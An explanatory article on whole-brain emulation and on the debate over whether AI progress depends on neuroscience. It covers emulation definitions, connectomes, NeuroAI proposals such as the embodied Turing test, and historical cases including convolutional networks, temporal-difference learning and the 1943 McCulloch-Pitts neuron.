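# Brain emulation and artificial intelligence: whether copying a brain in detail can inform AI, and whether it can be done

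## What brain emulation is and how it differs from simulation and from artificial neural networks

Brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In the usual proposal, researchers scan a particular brain in fine detail, convert the scan into software and run it. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found meaningful progress only in small animals, such as a millimetre-long worm and the fruit fly. Work on mice and humans had not gone past proofs of concept.

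People disagree about whether progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on understanding the brain, and whether a detailed copy of a brain would help. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether brain emulation is a realistic goal, given how complicated brains are. Both disputes depend on a few terms that people often use loosely.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

Brains process information mainly through neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically and chemically. *A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics* (2025) describes the three working parts of most neurons: branching dendrites collect incoming signals, the cell body (or soma) combines them, and a fibre called the axon carries the result to other cells. The axon usually carries this result as a spike, a brief electrical pulse. Spikes look much alike, so the information lies largely in which neurons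 fire and when.

A synapse is a junction between two neurons. When a spike arrives there, the sending cell releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and regard it as a basis of learning and memory. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, change how whole circuits respond. Not all neurons work this way. Some pass current directly to their neighbours through gap junctions, and in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, only a few neurons seem to spike. Many of the rest signal through smoothly varying voltages.

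A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The first connectome, that of *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 after some 15 years of largely manual work. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Such a map is static, and electron microscope images show little of the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires.

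### What an artificial neural network keeps and what it drops

An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes on the result:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b a constant and φ the simple function. Training changes the weights to reduce the network's errors. The design goes back to the perceptron, a neuron model of the 1950s, and keeps the broad outline of what biologists then knew about the brain: many units work in parallel, the connections between them vary in strength, and learning changes those strengths.

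Standard artificial neural networks leave out most other features of the brain. They have no spikes or spike timing, no neuromodulators, and no counterpart to the brain's many cell types. Engineers design their wiring rather than copying it from an animal. In *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired computing, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) points out that AI systems are trained and used in separate phases, whereas a brain can absorb new information and act on it at once.

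The artificial unit also leaves out what happens inside a single cell. To measure how much, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem trained an artificial network to reproduce the responses of one cortical neuron. The network needed five to eight layers, Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) reported. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins on the dendrites that pass current only when neurotransmitter arrives while the membrane is already active. They make a dendrite respond far more to simultaneous inputs than to the same inputs spread out in time. When the team removed the receptors' effect, a single-layer network was enough, according to *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025).

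This result is easy to overinterpret, because the target was a detailed computer model of a neuron, not a living cell, and enough simple units, stacked in layers, did reproduce it. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the complexity of transformers, the networks behind large language models, lies between their units, while the cortex also has a good deal of complexity inside its units. The number of layers needed to reproduce the modeled neuron doesn't show whether AI loses anything by this arrangement.

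### Simulation and emulation

The standard definitions come from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The report takes the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run software written for another by reproducing the other machine's processor and memory. It defines a simulation as matching a system's outward results, and an emulation as reproducing its internal causal dynamics, meaning the way each state of the system's parts brings about the next.

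They also give the distinction in mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, for instance the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every synapse. Let I be the input from the senses and O(t) the output. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

where f is the rule that carries the brain from one moment to the next and g is the rule that turns its state into behaviour. A computer model has a state X, an update rule F and an output rule G of its own. The model simulates the brain if, from a matching starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f up to a relabelling of states. Spelled out, there must be a one-to-one translation h from model states to brain states such that

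h(F(I, X)) = f(I, h(X))

Advancing the model one step and then translating its state into a brain state gives the same result as translating first and then advancing the brain one step.

A toy example illustrates the extra condition. Device A receives pulses and displays 1 if the number so far is odd and 0 if it is even. It contains one switch with two positions, 0 and 1, which flips at every pulse, and it displays the switch's position. Device B receives the same pulses but contains a counter that runs from 0 to 99 and then sticks, and it displays 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. The two displays agree for 99 pulses, so over that range B simulates A. B does not emulate A, because the switch's two positions cannot be matched one-to-one with the counter's hundred values. At the hundredth pulse A flips to 0, while B stays at 99 and still displays 1. No one could have predicted this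 difference from the displays on shorter runs alone. Device C, which differs from A only in that its switch positions are labelled "up" and "down", does emulate A.

The network that Beniaguev, Segev and London trained is a real example of device B. It reproduces a neuron's responses through layers of weighted sums and contains no dendrites or receptors.

Zanichelli and colleagues, who adopt the 2008 definitions, offer a thought experiment closer to everyday AI, in which a language model is trained on one person's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the stored memory, or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to reconstruct the memory, because a great many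 different brain states could have produced the same pages. Developers could presumably train the model to admit ignorance more often, but it still would not have the memory.

The mathematical definition is hard to apply strictly to brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference in the starting state grows until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulation that met this standard would behave in a way the original brain might have, though not necessarily as it did.

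Outside this literature, many neuroscientists call any running brain model a simulation, including models that start from measured wiring and aim to reproduce the brain's internal dynamics. Under the 2008 definitions, whether a model counts as a simulation or an emulation depends on what it reproduces. Zanichelli and colleagues have since proposed minimum criteria for calling a model an emulation.

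### Levels of detail and degrees of success

Whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the level of detail. A model might follow the correct rule for spikes but replace the underlying chemistry with a rough formula. It would emulate the brain at the level of spikes but only simulate it at the level of molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at a workshop in 2007.

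| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional modules, with wiring common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and changing synapses |
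| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages and currents across the cell membrane |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the protein complexes lie |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions and random motion of molecules |
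| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Much of the practical debate concerns the middle levels of the table. A common model at level 4 is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, slowly leaks charge and spikes when it reaches a threshold. Level 5 requires compartment models, which divide each neuron into many electrically linked pieces and so can represent events in separate dendrites. Ordinary artificial networks resemble level 3, but they don't copy any particular brain.

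Moving down the table steeply increases the computing power and data needed. It reduces the need for theory, because physicists understand the mechanics of molecules far better than anyone understands what a brain region computes. Researchers have not settled which level is enough.

A separate scale in the same report ranks how much a project has achieved. It begins with a parts list (an inventory of the brain's components and their properties) and a complete three-dimensional scan, which together make a brain database. None of these is an emulation, because none of them runs. The 2024 fly connectome belongs roughly at this stage.

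The next level is a functional brain emulation, which runs and shows basic activity of the right kind, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A species-generic emulation would have the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, without matching any individual. An individual brain emulation would resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills. If the original were a familiar animal, people who knew it should recognise the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom also list higher criteria, such as filling a person's social role and being conscious, but largely leave them aside.

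### How many neurons there are to copy

Five animals dominate the field, and their nervous systems differ in size by a factor of nearly 300 million.

| Animal | Neurons | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system of an adult hermaphrodite |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Brain, at about five days old |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | Brain of one adult female, without the nerve cord |
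| Mouse | about 70 million | Adult brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | Adult brain |

The worm's figure is an actual count of its neurons. *Hub connectivity, neuronal diversity, and gene expression in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* divides them into 20 in the pharynx, or throat, and 282 in the rest of the body. The fly's figure comes from tracing the cells of a single brain one by one. It excludes the nerve cord, roughly equivalent to a spinal cord, which has about 33,000 more neurons in males. The zebrafish figure is only for the larva, and an adult has about 10 million neurons.

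The well-known estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain rests on little data. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains, with a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. With so few brains, the 95% margin of error on the mean is 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion either way, which gives a range of 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, gives 61 to 73 billion. The combined range of 61 to 99 billion doesn't change the order of magnitude, so it hardly affects comparisons between species. But it makes Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a "whole brain" model hard to apply to humans, because the model must include at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain and the human total is uncertain by more than 10%.

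### Three claims that are often run together

Writers on brains and AI often fail to distinguish three claims: that AI needs neuroscience, that an emulation would inform AI, and that an emulation can be built. None of these implies either of the others.

The claim that AI depends on neuroscience sometimes takes the form that AI can advance only as fast as knowledge of the brain does. Someone can reject this claim and still think the brain is a useful source of ideas. Olin-Ammentorp takes roughly this position, granting that many modern advances in AI have no clear biological parallel but arguing that biological mechanisms could extend what AI systems do. Someone can also accept the claim and expect the necessary knowledge to come from ordinary experiments and theory, without emulation.

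The claim that an emulation would inform AI is conditional, so it could be true even if nobody ever builds one. Building one would not guarantee that it informs AI. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves think it possible to know all of a brain's parts and their interactions without learning how they produce intelligence, in which case the copy might be as puzzling as the original. A human emulation could still matter to AI because it would be a machine able to do human work, even if engineers learned nothing from it about designing other machines.

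Whether an emulation can be built depends on scanning, recording and computing, and the answer may differ between species. The summary published with the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, but warns that mouse and human brains pose problems beyond their size. A working fly emulation would therefore leave open whether a human brain can be emulated, and researchers would still have to find out separately what AI developers could learn from it.

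## The case that AI progress depends on understanding the brain

Many neuroscientists and some AI researchers think that progress in AI depends on progress in understanding the brain. Their argument starts from the fact that the human brain is the only system everyone agrees has general intelligence. They add that several of AI's main methods began as ideas about brains, and that current AI still lacks abilities that ordinary animals have. They conclude that AI developers will need further discoveries about the brain, or will at least benefit from them.

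The argument has three versions. The strongest is that nobody will build an AI with the full range of human abilities without learning more about the brain. A weaker version is that neuroscience speeds up AI progress, so developers who ignore it will make the same advances later or at greater cost. The weakest is that neuroscience only confirms which existing algorithms are promising.

Supporters often move between these versions. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) first describes neuroscience as a source of ideas that will accelerate AI research, and later predicts that those ideas will become "increasingly indispensable". But evidence that neuroscience has helped AI does not show that AI would have stalled without it.

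### Inspiration and validation

Hassabis and his co-authors all worked at DeepMind, the AI company he co-founded. They argue that the space of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast and that very few would work. The brain is one that does, so engineers can learn where to search by studying it. They expect two benefits, which they call inspiration and validation.

Inspiration means using findings about the brain to develop new algorithms. One example concerns catastrophic forgetting, in which an artificial network loses an old skill when it learns a new one, because training on the second task overwrites the weights used for the first. This happens much less in animals. Imaging studies found that when an animal learns a task, some of the tiny synapse-bearing protrusions on its dendrites grow and stay enlarged for months, even as the animal learns other things. When experimenters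 reversed the enlargement, the animal forgot the task.

These findings helped inspire a method called elastic weight consolidation, which slows learning in the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. A network that has learned task A and is now learning task B tries to minimise

L(w) = L_B(w) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here L_B is the network's error on task B, aᵢ is the value that weight wᵢ had at the end of task A, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how important task A is relative to task B. The second term penalizes moving a weight away from its old value, and the penalty is steepest for the weights that matter most to task A. The formula keeps only the idea of protecting important connections and does not model dendrites or proteins.

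Neuroscience can also validate existing algorithms. If an algorithm performs disappointingly but neuroscientists then find that the brain relies on something similar, Hassabis and colleagues would take this as a reason to put more effort into the algorithm, since it evidently can form part of a working intelligence.

Neither benefit requires a close copy of the brain. These authors call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement". They refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of understanding a biological system: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical mechanism that carries out the algorithm. They are interested in the goals and algorithms and consider the mechanism less relevant. They contrast their approach with the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reconstruct neural circuits in fine detail.

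### The embodied Turing test

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) makes the case for public investment in NeuroAI, which is research that uses neuroscience to design AI systems and AI to study brains. Its 27 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They acknowledge that AI has mostly drawn on decades-old neuroscience, and they see this as a missed opportunity because neuroscientists have since learned a great deal that few AI engineers know about.

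Their argument relies on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that abstract thought is a recent addition to much older skills for perceiving and moving. Moravec believed that abstract thought works only because those skills support it. If he was right, most of the work of building general AI is matching what animals can do, and the remaining step to human intelligence is comparatively small. Neuroscientists can help with the larger part because they have studied rats, mice and monkeys far more closely than they have been able to study human reasoning.

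The authors therefore propose a new goal for the field, the embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulated body in a simulated world, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

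Researchers would run the test species by species, from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates. For each species they would need:

- recordings of real animals covering much of what the species does, which three-dimensional video tracking now makes easier to collect
- a realistic model of the body, with its skeleton, muscles and tendons
- a physics simulator in which the artificial animal can act
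- recordings of brain activity and maps of neural wiring, to guide the design of the controller

Different groups could test different abilities, such as fine motor control, memory or social behaviour, but would share standards and software so that they could compare results and hold competitions. Successful virtual animals could later be built as robots. Zador and colleagues ask funders for training for researchers in both fields, more basic research on neural computation, and a shared computing platform, which they compare to a particle accelerator.

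They set no numerical pass mark, and "indistinguishable" will mean different things depending on which behaviours a group records and how precisely. The test also measures only behaviour, so an artificial mouse that is only a simulation could pass it. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard that also compares the model's internal activity with measurements from real brains, allowing for normal differences between individuals.

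### The programme from the 2025 workshop

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought about seventy researchers and programme managers to Arlington, Virginia, to discuss NeuroAI. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, including personal statements by the participants. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) turn the discussions into a research programme in a shorter paper of the same title. They identify three gaps in current AI and match each with principles from neuroscience.

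| Gap in current AI | Principles from neuroscience | What engineers would build |
|---|---|---|
| Acting in the physical world | Designing the body and its controller together; learning by predicting the results of one's own actions | Robots that cope with unfamiliar objects and surfaces |
| Brittle learning that mostly stops after training | Memory systems that work at different speeds; neuromodulators that control when and how much to learn; layers of control | Systems that keep learning without losing old skills |
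| Heavy use of energy and data | Sparse signalling, in which few neurons are active at once; memory and computation in the same place; useful wiring before learning starts | Low-power chips, and networks that start from structured rather than random weights |

The physical-world principles are based on the observation that animals' bodies handle part of their control. Tendons store and release energy during walking, so the nervous system has less to compute. A human fingertip has roughly 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. Most robots, by contrast, have rigid bodies and few sensors, and separate teams usually design the hardware and the control system.

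The authors' best worked example of learning is the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when the head moves. It acts in about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to take part. New glasses make the reflex slightly wrong. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, detects that the image is slipping and corrects the reflex over hours or days, and a faster circuit then takes over the new setting. The authors want AI systems to combine slow learning with fast execution in the same way, with simple, predictable controllers at the bottom and flexible learned ones above.

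They put the energy used to train a leading language model at about 50 gigawatt-hours and the power of a human brain at about 20 watts. At that rate, a brain would take about 285,000 years to use as much energy. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because developers train a model once and then serve many users with it, and because a newborn's brain starts with wiring that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to refine.

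Zador and colleagues argue that bigger models with more data and computing power are unlikely to close these gaps on their own. Even if they are right, neuroscience may not close them either, because engineers can also invent new methods without consulting biology. Zador and colleagues themselves mention learned controllers that fly racing drones at champion level and let robots walk on natural terrain. They acknowledge that the evidence for predictive coding, the theory of the cortex behind one of their principles, is still contested.

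They grant that AI now writes working software and solves open problems in mathematics. This fits poorly with the 2023 argument, which treated animal skills as the foundation and abstract reasoning as a modest further step, because AI has made great progress on reasoning first. Moravec may have been right about how human thought evolved, but machines have evidently not had to follow the same order.

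### Where the participants disagree

The workshop did not produce a single view. In their personal statements, for example, researchers disagree about how closely to imitate the brain. Tobi Delbruck of ETH Zurich, who has spent decades building brain-inspired hardware, writes that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while ordinary digital chips kept improving. Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories wants closer imitation. He complains that researchers long had so little data that they could justify almost any idea by pointing to the brain. He argues that full connectomes and very large computers now allow them to discard the bad ideas and embrace the brain's variety and randomness.

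Participants also differ about large language models. Michael Stryker, a neurobiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks it is naive to expect correlations among words to produce what evolution produced, and says that these systems have no model of the world. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls transformers a good first step and says developers might add a body and connections that change quickly during use. Shihab Shamma of the University of Maryland considers far more capable AI inevitable within a few decades and worries about its consequences.

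Christopher Kanan of the University of Rochester would drop the term "artificial general intelligence" because it covers two different goals. One is a system that can do most economically valuable work, and he thinks current methods are heading roughly there. The other is a mind that learns continually and pursues its own goals as a human does, which he does not expect from language models. If he is right, neuroscience could be necessary for human-like AI but not for most of what companies are trying to build.

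Others doubt that more brain data will be enough. Steven Zucker of Yale expects the field to hit a ceiling without new theory. John Doyle, retired from the California Institute of Technology, thinks the workshop neglected control theory, the mathematics of keeping systems stable, which engineers developed largely outside neuroscience. Stryker, who criticizes language models, admits that neurobiologists are "still clueless" about how the human brain represents symbols and other minds. If AI must wait for that knowledge, the coupling argument is a reason to expect slow progress, at least on those abilities.

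### From principles to a copy

Most of these researchers want principles from the brain, not a copy of it. The working group on learning at the 2025 workshop warned against copying brain structures for their own sake and asked for a specific hypothesis about why each structure helps. The coupling argument supports brain emulation only on the further assumption that some of the principles AI needs can be discovered with a detailed, running model of a brain but not through ordinary experiments and theory.

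The 2026 programme comes close to making this case. Zador and colleagues propose a series of "digital twins", brain models based on connectomes and connected to simulated bodies. They think a coarse model of the mouse brain is feasible within five years, a primate model in about ten and a human one in about twenty. They write that the human model would be a source of design principles that "cannot currently be derived from first principles", but they do not defend this claim at length. Not every twin would be an emulation, since a coarse model might only simulate the mouse.

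Huyck and Mitchell (2018), in *CABots and Other Neural Agents*, argue that the best way to build an AI that passes Turing's test is to follow human psychology and human neural functioning, because this reuses mechanisms already known to be sufficient for intelligence. This supports the claim that copying saves effort, but it does not show that other approaches must fail. The mechanisms are also known to be sufficient only if the copy includes everything relevant, and a partial copy might leave out a mechanism that the rest depend on.

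Those who think abstraction is enough can point to elastic weight consolidation, which took one useful idea from the study of synapses without reproducing the biology. Hassabis and colleagues add that working at the level of algorithms lets engineers use what computers do well. Critics of NeuroAI go further and say that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues answered in 2023 that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that anyone who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land on a branch would benefit from studying them again. This is a fair defence of studying the brain, but it doesn't show that engineers need to copy one in detail.

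A better reply is that nobody knows in advance which details to leave out. The same authors say the greatest challenge for NeuroAI is working out which features of the brain's circuits, biophysics and chemistry matter for AI and which engineers can ignore. With a working emulation, researchers could test this by removing one feature at a time, such as a class of neuromodulators, and checking whether the model still learned or remembered.

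But the builders of the emulation would face the same choice before they had anything to experiment on. They could include every detail, which would take enormous resources, or guess which details matter. Smaller models partly avoid this problem. Researchers have already combined the fly connectome with recordings and modelling to work out computations in the fly's visual system, without emulating a whole fly. An emulation could therefore be useful for finding principles, but there is little support so far for the stronger claim that some principles can be found in no other way.

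Alexander Ororbia of the Rochester Institute of Technology, one of the participants, argues that a living system's computations are inseparable from the physical material that carries them out. If he is right, engineers should learn from living matter, but a brain emulation running on ordinary computers would miss part of what they need to learn.

### What would count against the argument

The claim that neuroscience is necessary for AI progress would be refuted if engineers passed the embodied Turing test for a mouse, and then built a system with the full range of human abilities, without using new findings about the brain. Supporters of the claim would have to agree beforehand on what counts as new. Artificial neural networks descend from a 1940s model of the neuron, so if that origin counts, every future success of such networks could be attributed to neuroscience, and none could refute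 the claim.

The workshop's group on embodiment hypothesizes that general intelligence requires a body, which raises a similar problem. The group allows that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, but reserves "actual" general intelligence for agents that interact with the world. Unless someone specifies a task that distinguishes the two, a system without a body could match humans on every test and still not count as actually intelligent in this general sense. Even if the hypothesis is true, roboticists could build bodies without learning anything more about brains.

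Testing whether neuroscience speeds up AI would require comparing brain-derived methods with alternatives that had similar funding and computing power. The claim would be weaker if the brain-derived methods usually did worse, if their advantage disappeared with more training data, or if engineers regularly developed the same methods independently and just as soon. Ankit Patel, a neuroscientist and engineer at Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University, doubts the claim. According to *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, he said that building powerful AI no longer requires insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power. He wanted a higher bar for funding experiments that promise to advance AI.

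Patel did make an exception for the brain's ability to learn from few examples, which he thought might lead to more efficient algorithms. Patricia Churchland of the University of California, San Diego, suggested that neuroscience could also contribute to motor control. These areas are close to the gaps that the 2025 workshop identified. But the workshop's participants, who want NeuroAI to grow, also listed a shortage of success stories, or at least visible ones, among its weaknesses.

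The claim that neuroscience can confirm good algorithms depends on how well resemblance to the brain predicts success in engineering. Let p be the chance that neuroscientists would find an algorithm in the brain if it is a useful component of general intelligence, and q the chance if it is not. Finding it multiplies the odds that the algorithm is useful by p/q. Since evolution keeps accidents and compromises as well as good solutions, q could be fairly large. Researchers could estimate the ratio by recording which algorithms have apparent counterparts in the brain before anyone knows how well they will perform. If p and q were about equal, finding an algorithm in the brain would give engineers no reason to persist with it.

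## The case that AI advances without neuroscience

Some neuroscientists doubt that AI has gained much from the study of the brain. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Samuel Gershman of Harvard University (2024) argues that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from neuroscience, and that ideas mostly moved from engineering into neuroscience. He thinks brain research can give AI developers useful hints but that they can make progress without it.

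### Data without a theory

Most NeuroAI researchers want to learn principles from the brain. Gershman replies that nobody can simply observe a principle. A recording shows which neurons fired and when, but a researcher must already have some idea of what structure to look for in it. Data-analysis software doesn't remove that need, because someone has to choose the software and interpret its output.

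In his view, the ideas that neuroscientists look for have mostly come from other fields. Theories of how sensory neurons encode the world efficiently came from Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication. Models of memory in which a network settles into a stable pattern came from the physics of large collections of particles, and models in which neurons accumulate evidence for a decision came from statistics. Elastic weight consolidation, the remedy for catastrophic forgetting, also took its formula from statistical theory, though studies of synapses suggested the idea.

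Having complete data about a system does not guarantee understanding it. Developers know every connection strength in the language model behind ChatGPT, but according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, this has not produced a deep understanding of how it works.

The argument shows that brain data alone are not enough, which few NeuroAI researchers would deny. Data can still help researchers choose between plausible theories. Supporters of NeuroAI can also reply that they only ever meant loose inspiration, since nobody could transfer every detail of a brain. Gershman agrees about the details but thinks this defence makes the claim nearly empty, because almost any resemblance could then count as inspiration. Choosing which details to keep also requires a theory. He therefore examines two of the best-known cases of AI borrowing from biology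 to see what engineers actually took.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network recognises objects by sliding small pattern detectors, called filters, across an image. For a single row of pixels x₁, x₂, … and a filter three pixels wide, the output at position i is

yᵢ = φ(w₁xᵢ + w₂xᵢ₊₁ + w₃xᵢ₊₂ + b)

The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that detects an edge on the left of the image also detects one on the right. Sharing the weights also reduces the number the network has to learn. A filter of five by five pixels fits into an image of 28 by 28 pixels in 576 positions, so the network learns 25 weights instead of the 14,400 it would need with a separate filter at each position. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects.

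The design of convolutional networks draws on research into the visual cortex. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Cells of one type, which they called simple cells, each responded to light in a small region of the visual field, called the cell's receptive field. They later described layers of cells that responded to more complex features. Kunihiko Fukushima based a network called the neocognitron on these findings in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained the first practical convolutional network, which read handwritten digits.

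Gershman found that the 1959 paper contradicts the assumption of identical filters. Some receptive fields had a long, narrow centre with wide flanks on both sides, some were lopsided, and some had only two regions side by side. Their sizes ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field, a wide spread given that the sharp centre of human gaze covers about 1 degree. Thirty-six of the cells responded to only one eye, and nine responded to either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel added that receptive fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze. Fukushima and his successors left out this variety. Their assumption was biologically false but very useful, because it allowed the weights to be the same everywhere.

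So the design came only partly from biology. Its local detectors and layers of increasing complexity follow Hubel and Wiesel, but the engineers added the shared weights. They could do this because a handwritten 7 means the same thing anywhere on the page, and because a computer can store one set of weights and reuse it. A brain needs separate synapses for each position, so a network that copied the cat's cortex more faithfully would have had far more weights to learn.

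### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. Rewards often come late, which makes it hard to tell which earlier actions deserve the credit. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, deals with the delay by learning from changes in the program's own predictions. Let V(s) be the program's estimate of the future reward it can expect from situation s. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates an error

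δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. It then corrects the old estimate by a fraction α of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose a chess program rates its chance of winning at 50%, and a few moves later at 70%. With γ set to 1 and no reward yet, δ is 0.2. The program can raise its estimate of the earlier position without waiting for the game to end.

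Sutton and Barto also wanted to explain classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event, such as a bell, predicts another, such as food. They published a major paper on it in 1981 and a book chapter in 1990. Gershman points out that both drew on largely the same animal experiments, but only the chapter used temporal-difference learning. If the data had been a powerful source of ideas, he argues, Sutton and Barto might have found the algorithm in 1981. The difference by 1990 was that they had worked out exactly what problem a reinforcement learner has to solve.

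This is good evidence that the data were not sufficient, but weaker evidence that they were unimportant. An unexplained result can keep researchers working on a problem for years before they solve it, and Sutton and Barto drew on animal learning throughout. Even so, the case gives little support to the claim that AI depends on neuroscience, because nearly all of the relevant evidence was about animal behavior, and neuroscientists worked out most of the brain mechanisms later.

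### The 1943 neuron

Gershman deliberately sets aside older and more general ideas about neural computation, including the best example of neuroscience informing AI. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Their model neuron fires if the number of active inputs reaches a threshold. With two inputs, it computes "A and B" if the threshold is two and "A or B" if the threshold is one. Networks of these units can carry out logical calculations.

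The McCulloch and Pitts model influenced both computer design and neural networks. Their paper was the only work John von Neumann cited in his 1945 report setting out the design of the modern digital computer. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections in the brain strengthen with use, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt combined this idea with the McCulloch and Pitts model in the perceptron, the ancestor of today's neural networks.

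The model was poor biology. The historian of science Matthew Cobb calls it "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). He mentions a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs whose firing rate signals how far the body has stretched, which an on-off unit cannot do. In the same article, Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a founder of computational neuroscience, says McCulloch and Pitts were in a sense describing the first artificial neural network. These views don't really conflict, since an inaccurate theory of the brain can still lead engineers to a good machine. The 1943 paper also partly fits Gershman's account, because McCulloch and Pitts brought formal logic to the neuron rather than finding it there.

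Later advances drew less on the brain. Backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train networks with many layers, did not come directly from neuroscience, according to Quanta Magazine. The transformer's link to the brain is more disputed. Zador and colleagues trace its "attention" mechanism to the way the cortex gives more processing to relevant inputs. But the mechanism scores how strongly each word relates to every other word, which is not what most neuroscientists mean by attention, so the shared name is weak evidence that engineers took the idea from the cortex. The mechanism also multiplies two sets of activity together, which is an awkward operation for neurons. According to The Transmitter, transformers displaced recurrent networks, which were more like the brain.

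### Convergence

Gershman suggests that AI researchers use the brain as a check on ideas they already have. He calls this convergence, and it is close to what Hassabis and colleagues call validation. The idea is that finding an engineer's algorithm in the brain is a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for human-like intelligence. He treats convergence only as a guide, most useful when the usual tests can't distinguish between competing algorithms.

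Dopamine is the standard example. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how dopamine neurons in monkeys fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the animals had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead. If the juice failed to come, their firing dipped. The temporal-difference error δ in the algorithm that Sutton had published nine years earlier behaves in the same way. It is positive when a reward is unexpected, zero when the program fully predicted the reward and negative when a predicted reward doesn't arrive.

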